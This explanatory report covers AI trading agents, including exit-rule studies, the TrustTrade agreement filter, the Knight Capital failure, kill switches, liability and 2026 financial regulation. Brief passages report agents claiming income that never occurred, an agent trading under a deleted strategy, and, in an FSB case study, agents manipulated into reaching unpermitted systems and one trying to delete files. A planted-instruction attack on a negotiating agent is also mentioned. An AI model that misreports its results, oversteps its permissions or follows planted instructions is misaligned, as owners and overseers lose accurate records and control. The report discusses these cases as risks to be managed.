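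A fixed rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain beat the agents' own exits by an average of 0.39 percentage points per position. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding forced closures. However, none of the 16 exit rules the researchers tested would have made the agents profitable. The simulation also assumed that every order went through at the current price, whereas a real stop-loss can sell for much less when prices are falling fast.

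A protective rule also works only if its orders reach the market. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 positions opened without their protective orders because the system had hit a quota on such orders. Barton and colleagues recommend submitting the position and its protective order together, so that either both are placed or neither is.

The study indirectly supports keeping records outside the agent. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing the strategy three weeks later. Others reported income from payments that the simulated exchange never made. The researchers therefore calculated profits from the trade record and ignored the agents' own figures. They didn't compare agents with and without an external ledger, so it's unknown how much one helps.

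Limits can also reduce profits. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) tested agents in a synthetic market. An agent earned more, 47%, without a program that enforced risk limits, but the market rejected an average of 62 of its orders, compared with 22 when the program was used. Capping each position at 20% of the account led to a 24% return and the smallest drawdown of any setting, while a 50% cap led to a 46% return. If the synthetic market had fewer crashes than real markets, the results understate the value of the 20% cap.

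Outside trading, the poker solver and the alert-triage system from earlier sections did much better than models working alone. But both also changed how the decision was made, so their results support better scaffolds in general more than they support limits.

### TrustTrade and the value of agreement

Limits on orders do not filter out false information. In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) tried to do this by giving more weight to claims on which several agents agree. They argue that trading agents usually treat every source as equally reliable. In their trading simulation, 19 Harvard students and staff relied mainly on prices and company accounts, and less on news and social media.

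TrustTrade has agents running on different models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4, write separate reports on a company's accounts, market data, news and public sentiment. A scoring step compares the claims in these reports. In the most reproducible version, software measures how similar two claims are in meaning and how close their numbers are:

similarity = λ × (similarity in meaning) + (1 − λ) × (closeness of the numbers)

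Here λ sets how much the wording counts relative to the numbers. Claims from different reports that are similar enough form a group, which gets a score:

score = α × support + (1 − α) × cohesion

The score combines support, which is the share of reports that contain the claim, and cohesion, which is the average similarity within the group. α sets the balance between them. Suppose three of four reports put a company's sales growth at about 12%, and their average similarity is 0.9. If α is 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.83. A takeover rumour that appears in only one report has support of 0.25, so the system gives it less weight even if it is true.

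Two other parts supply more dependable information. Ordinary code calculates price trends and volatility, and a memory stores past trades, with software adding each trade's return only once enough time has passed to know it. Language models summarise whether recent results are improving, and the trading agent reads the summaries before its next decision.

Li and colleagues tested the system on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024. Filtering by agreement raised the average return from about 10% to 26%, but also raised the largest drawdown from about 3% to 8%. The price calculations added about 1% to the return and slightly reduced the drawdown. The memory then reduced the drawdown further, but also slightly lowered the return.

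The higher return with the filter is less impressive than it looks, because the return was a little over three times the drawdown both before and after filtering. Taking larger positions could have had much the same effect, especially as Nvidia's share price rose by more than 80% that quarter. Some of the models' training data may also have included the prices.

A second test avoided that problem by trading day by day from January 1 to February 18, 2026, using only information available at the time. TrustTrade had higher returns and lower risk than the systems it was compared with, but a seven-week test on three technology shares is too small to rule out luck. Li and colleagues also tried adding a language model as a risk manager, but dropped it because it mostly repeated the trading agent's decisions and brought no consistent benefit.

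As with the nine agents that shared a signal, agreement adds little evidence when the reports come from the same source. Suppose a rumour has a 50% chance of being true, and an agent would report it 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. One report raises the probability to 82%, and three independent reports raise it to 99%. But if all three agents read the same article, the probability stays at 82%.

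Agents on the same model have even more in common. In Barton and colleagues' first group, every agent ran on the same Qwen model, and 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. Counting those purchases as 1,544 separate opinions would have badly overstated the evidence for buying. Even with different models, catching a false article requires checking another source, such as the company's own filing.

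### How Knight Capital failed to stop its software

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital failed to stop trading software that bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the events.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. When the firm installed new code on the router's eight servers, a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, so on the missed server, the switch turned Power Peg back on.

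Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop once an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the old function. As a result, the eighth server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled, and it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router.

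Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The screen also wasn't connected to the router, so exceeding the limit didn't stop the trading. At the average rate that morning, a working limit would have stopped it in about a second.

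Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had people watching, monitoring software and a numerical limit, but the limit wasn't linked to any control that could stop orders. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have revealed the fault, even if no one understood its cause. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million for breaking a rule that requires such controls.

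### What remains after an agent stops

After Knight stopped the router, the firm still held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy. These were different stocks, so Knight couldn't rely on gains on one side to cover losses on the other.

An AI agent can leave unfinished work in any of the three fields:

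| Agent's task | What may remain | What someone has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Open positions and orders waiting at the broker | Decide which to close and which to protect |
| Negotiating | An offer that the other side can still accept | Withdraw it or prepare to honour it |
| Containing an attack | Two of five infected laptops isolated | Isolate the other three |

A kill switch that cancels every waiting order may also cancel the stop-losses that protect open positions. Selling everything at once can push prices down and increase the loss. A firm therefore needs to decide in advance whether "stop" means opening no new positions, cancelling orders or closing everything. In the last row, the intruder still controls three laptops and may have noticed that two others disappeared.

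Switching off the model may not stop the agent's actions. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that tasks already in a queue can continue, and that systems built to survive failures may restart in another data centre. Firms need to be able to cancel the agent's passwords, block its tools and freeze its queues.

The DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator that isn't official guidance, divides the resilience of financial firms into speed, reach, authority and trust. Speed is whether a firm can fix a weakness before an attacker uses it, and reach is how much the firm depends on shared suppliers. Authority is whether the firm controls the results of an agent's work as well as which actions the agent may take. For example, an agent could make 500 trades that are each permitted but together leave the firm with a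 position it didn't want.

After a stop, a firm has to get the service running again, complete unfinished work and reconcile the results. It also has to restore confidence in its identities, data and transaction records. With a trading agent, the firm has to compare every order the agent requested with the broker's record before letting it trade again. An agent that restarts from its own notes may repeat an order that went through just before the stop.

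## Who is responsible for an agent's losses, and what do regulators require?

Technical limits can cap an agent's losses, but someone still has to bear the losses they don't prevent. Suppose a retail investor tells an agent to buy 100 shares at $44, and the agent buys 1,000. The price falls to $40 before the investor notices, so the loss is $4,000 instead of $400. In principle, the investor, the broker or the company that built the agent could have to bear the extra $3,600.

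Under the brokers' terms, it falls on the investor. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reviewed the disclosures of US platforms that offer trading agents and found that all of them leave the risk of a bad trade with the customer:

| Platform | What the customer accepts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | All risk from trades by a connected agent | Separate account, a notification for each trade, and support staff who can compare the instruction with what the agent did |
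| Public | Responsibility for checking the instructions and judging whether the strategy is suitable | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi | The final decision on every trade | The customer sets the rules in advance and can backtest them |
| Coinbase | Full responsibility for their own trading | Separate account with limits on capital, assets and trade size |

Robinhood's comparison could prove that the agent made the mistake, but under the terms, that doesn't oblige anyone else to pay for it.

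SIPC, the US scheme that protects brokerage customers, wouldn't help either. It replaces up to $500,000 of missing assets when a broker fails, and no assets are missing here. Exchanges can cancel trades made at prices far from the market, but this agent bought the wrong number of shares at the market price.

### When could the broker or the developer have to pay?

A broker's terms can't waive its obligations under US securities law, including the duty to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending an investment. If the broker's own agent picked a plainly unsuitable share, the customer could argue that the broker had recommended it. The argument is much weaker if the customer connected an outside agent. It also doesn't fit the 1,000-share mistake well, because the agent recommended nothing. In that case, the customer would probably have to show that the broker was careless,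 for instance by ignoring a known fault in its own agent.

A claim against the developer is even harder. Developers usually limit their liability in their terms, and product liability law mostly covers injuries and damaged property. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. But it leaves out purely financial losses, so it wouldn't cover the $3,600. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, then withdrew it in 2025.

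About 26% of UK consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services*, the full report of the Mills Review (Mills, 2026). Few of them realise that the formal routes to compensation don't apply to that advice.

### When does an agent's deal bind its principal?

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else. An AI agent isn't a person, so courts tend to treat it as a tool of whoever uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had received wrong information about refunds from its chatbot, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

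A principal therefore usually can't escape a deal by showing that the agent disobeyed. Suppose the car buyer from the negotiation section sets a limit of $10,000 and the agent agrees to pay $10,400. If the seller had no reason to suspect a limit, the buyer will probably have to pay or compensate the seller. The law treats human representatives similarly, in that a secret limit on their authority doesn't count against someone who reasonably relied on that authority.

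The buyer could tell the seller about the limit, but that would reveal the buyer's reservation price. It is safer to announce that no deal is final until a person confirms it, but the seller can then also back out while waiting.

If the seller tricked the buyer's agent with a planted instruction, the buyer has a better case, because victims of fraud can generally cancel a contract. A court would still have to decide whether text that misled only a machine counts as fraud.

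Under English law and legal systems based on it, a party that knows the other has made a mistake about a basic term, such as the price, can't enforce the contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court applied this rule to trades made by software. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew, because the program only followed fixed instructions. It found that he hadn't known of any mistake, so Quoine was wrong to reverse the trades. One of the five judges disagreed.

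That approach is hard to apply to a language model. Suppose a seller's agent offers the $21,000 machine for $2,100. The buyer's agent writes in its reasoning that the price must be a typing error, then accepts. Nobody at the buyer's firm knew about the error, but the firm's records contain what looks very much like knowledge of it.

### What must a firm that trades automatically do?

Trading firms have had binding rules on automation for years. The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, which Knight Capital broke, dates from 2010. It applies to brokers that send their own or their customers' orders to an exchange. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading are in a law called MiFID II and a detailed regulation under it, and the UK kept them when it left the EU. The rules apply to investment firms whose software decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human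 involvement, as trading agents do.

| | US market access rule | EU and UK algorithmic trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | A credit or capital limit for each customer, and blocks on orders with an abnormal price or size and on apparent duplicates | Limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on how often a strategy can run before a person must re-enable it |
| Testing | A yearly review of the controls, but no test of the trading strategy | Tests before the firm uses an algorithm or substantially updates it, away from the live market, plus a yearly self-assessment |
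| Stopping | The controls must block orders that break the limits, but the rule names no kill switch | A function that can cancel all unfilled orders at once, and live monitoring that raises alerts within five seconds |

The limits suit AI agents well because they apply to the order, however the agent arrived at it. But they mainly protect the broker and the market. The broker's controls can't detect that a customer wanted 100 shares when the agent orders 1,000. At $44 a share, that order costs $44,000, which is normal for the market, so the controls will let it through if the account holds enough money.

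The stopping rules also fit, though they don't deal with positions that are already open.

The testing requirements fit AI agents worst. The EU rules require a firm to ensure that its algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways. A firm can't inspect a language model's rules as it can fixed code, so it has to sample the agent's behaviour. An agent that places a badly wrong order once in 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 decisions. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,000 decisions in a row without such an error. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test.

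It is also unclear what counts as a substantial update, since even a reworded prompt changed how Nof1's models traded. A developer may also change a model without changing its name, and an agent with memory changes a little every day. A cautious firm would retest after any change to the model or the standing instructions and limit what the agent can carry over from one day to the next.

Under the EU regulation, a firm that buys its trading software from someone else remains fully responsible for these duties, even though it can't inspect most commercial models.

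### What did regulators do about agents in 2026?

They published a great deal, but almost none of it is binding.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that the current rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind. She added that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do is unlikely to be realistic. She suggested that firms might need more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements, but did not propose specific ones.

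Mills is more confident in the existing framework. The UK's Senior Managers Regime holds named executives accountable for parts of a firm's business. None of the firms that contributed to the review wanted to change this, but they wanted to know how to comply as they automate more. The two positions are compatible, since an executive can be accountable for an agent without approving each of its actions. But Mills says that accountability becomes harder to trace as agents gain autonomy, and that full autonomy is unlikely to fit well with the current rules. The review makes seven recommendations, including AI tools that would let the FCA detect problems across many firms. The FCA's board and executives will decide which to adopt.

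Breeden also raised the possibility of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. US exchanges already pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, except late in the session. Stopping only agents' trades would require identifying their orders. EU and UK firms must already report which algorithm made a trading decision, but an order from a retail customer's own agent could look like any other order from that customer.

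In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that using agents safely requires knowing which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permissions (*Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2026). It wanted rapid answers on accountability, liability and compensation, and noted that some banks had restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. It also told firms to test whether agents stay within their objectives and constraints instead of assuming that they do. The committee can issue formal directions and recommendations, but none of those listed in the record concerns agents.

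The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published 12 recommended practices in October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them. Four cover governance of the whole organisation, such as clear responsibilities and oversight by senior leaders. The other eight cover individual systems, including risk assessment, choice of technology, human oversight and dependence on outside suppliers. In one of the FSB's case studies, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete files.

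The practices are voluntary, and the June draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that the FSB's decisions create no legal obligations. The practices may still matter because supervisors can use them to judge whether a firm has met its binding duties. Freas, Werry and Simon (2026), in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, expect the practices to influence supervision, and they advise financial firms to compare their arrangements with the practices.

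In December, Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, called for firms to strengthen their governance of autonomous AI, restrict which systems agents can reach and monitor what agents do, according to EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance*. FINMA is also examining when a person should review an agent's actions. It had already warned in 2024 that autonomous systems make it harder to allocate responsibility within a firm. According to Mondaq, that guidance created no new duties but explained how FINMA expects firms to meet existing ones.

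In its 2026 oversight report, the US regulator FINRA told brokers to develop procedures for hallucinations and to watch for agents that exceed the authority their users meant to give them (Lichtenberg 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). The report explains FINRA's existing rules and adds none. By contrast, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, argued in July for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*). Summarising research would probably count as low-risk, but trading a client's money would be much harder to describe that way.

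| Measure | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| US market access rule; EU and UK algorithmic trading rules | Yes |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Yes |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | No, but the rules it explains are |
| FINMA's 2024 guidance | No, but the duties it explains are |
| FINMA's December call | It states what the supervisor expects |
| FSB's 12 practices | No |
| Mills Review | No, it makes recommendations to the FCA |
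| Breeden's speech and the November assessment | No |

### When a security agent causes the incident

Incident-reporting rules can apply even when there is no attacker. Suppose a bank's security agent isolates the payment system because of a false alarm, and customers can't pay for several hours. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a reportable incident is an unplanned event that harms a firm's systems or services, whatever its cause. If the outage is serious enough, the bank must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. US banks have 36 hours after determining that a serious incident has occurred.

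The reporting deadline depends on when the firm becomes aware of an incident. If an agent closes a real attack as harmless, nobody at the firm may know about it for weeks. Not knowing doesn't necessarily excuse the firm, because DORA also requires it to have ways of detecting unusual activity promptly. A record of what the agent searched before closing the alert would help both the firm and the regulator establish whether the firm's process was reasonable.

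Rules on operational resilience also affect how much an agent may do. UK financial firms must set the longest disruption they can tolerate for each important service and show that they can stay within that limit. If a bank can tolerate four hours without payments but needs two days to reconnect an isolated server, an agent that isolates a server by mistake could put the bank in breach. The bank would have to restrict the agent or find a faster way to recover.

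On November 19, UK regulators proposed new expectations for managing cyber risk. From March 18, 2027, firms must also report which outside suppliers they depend on. The Treasury brought five more technology suppliers under direct oversight in November, but the Financial Policy Committee says this regime only partly addresses the risks from the most advanced AI.

### Can escrow or insurance cover the loss?

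Another approach is to agree in advance who will pay. In April, researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two startups proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of open-source rules for handling money when an agent fails. Lichtenberg describes its three parts:

- Escrow holds the agent's fee and releases it only after someone has verified the work.
- Collateral is money that the agent's provider puts up before the agent can touch the user's funds.
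- Underwriting, which is optional, brings in a third party that charges a premium and reimburses the user if the agent fails.

Escrow is enough for a report or a set of slides, where the user mainly risks the fee. It does little for trading, because if an agent charges $10 and loses $4,000, escrow returns only the $10. The researchers therefore consider underwriting essential when an agent handles money before anyone can check the result.

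The premium depends on how often agents fail, which few firms know. If an agent fails once in 200 tasks and each failure costs $4,000, the average loss is $20 per task, so the underwriter must charge more than that. If the agent instead fails once in 50 tasks, the average loss is $80, and an underwriter charging $25 would lose an average of $55 per task. The researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk will be the main difficulty.

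Shared errors make this worse. If 10,000 customers each buy cover for one task, the underwriter expects to pay out about $200,000. If they all use the same model and an update makes it fail for all of them at once, the underwriter owes $40 million. Insurers can cover houses because most don't burn down on the same day, but they can't count on failures being independent when agents run on one model.

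The contract also has to define failure. Buying 1,000 shares when the instruction was for 100 is clearly a failure, and software can verify it by comparing the two numbers. Selling a share just before its price recovers may only be bad luck. An underwriter that covered every losing trade would encourage customers to gamble, since they would keep the gains and pass on the losses.

### New rules or existing ones?

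The case for relying on existing rules is that they mostly concern results, so they apply whatever technology is used. Swiss courts have already held that the same duties apply whether a person or an algorithm carries out a process, according to Mondaq. Detailed rules for agents could also go out of date quickly, since developers released more than 20 leading models while Mills was writing his review. A test that a regulator had specified for agents in late 2025 might already be wrong for current ones.

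Others think regulators have been too slow. Insurance Journal reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, though the Bank disagreed. The strongest reason for new rules is that existing ones regulate firms one at a time, and no single firm can see when many firms' agents are reacting to the same information.

Rules about who pays for losses also affect how many mistakes happen. Many economists argue that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. If mix-ups over order size cost customers an average of $5 a year each, and a developer could prevent most of them for $1 per customer, making the developer pay would give it a reason to prevent them. Customers can check their orders, but they can't repair the model. By the same argument, customers should often bear the losses from a badly chosen strategy, because they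 decided how much risk to take.

Apart from testing, existing rules work fairly well for a broker or fund that runs its own agent. They cover the retail investor with 1,000 unwanted shares much less well, because the broker carried out a valid order and the developer may not be a financial firm. Mills lists this regulatory boundary first among his recommendations, since general-purpose AI tools could shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight from any financial regulator.
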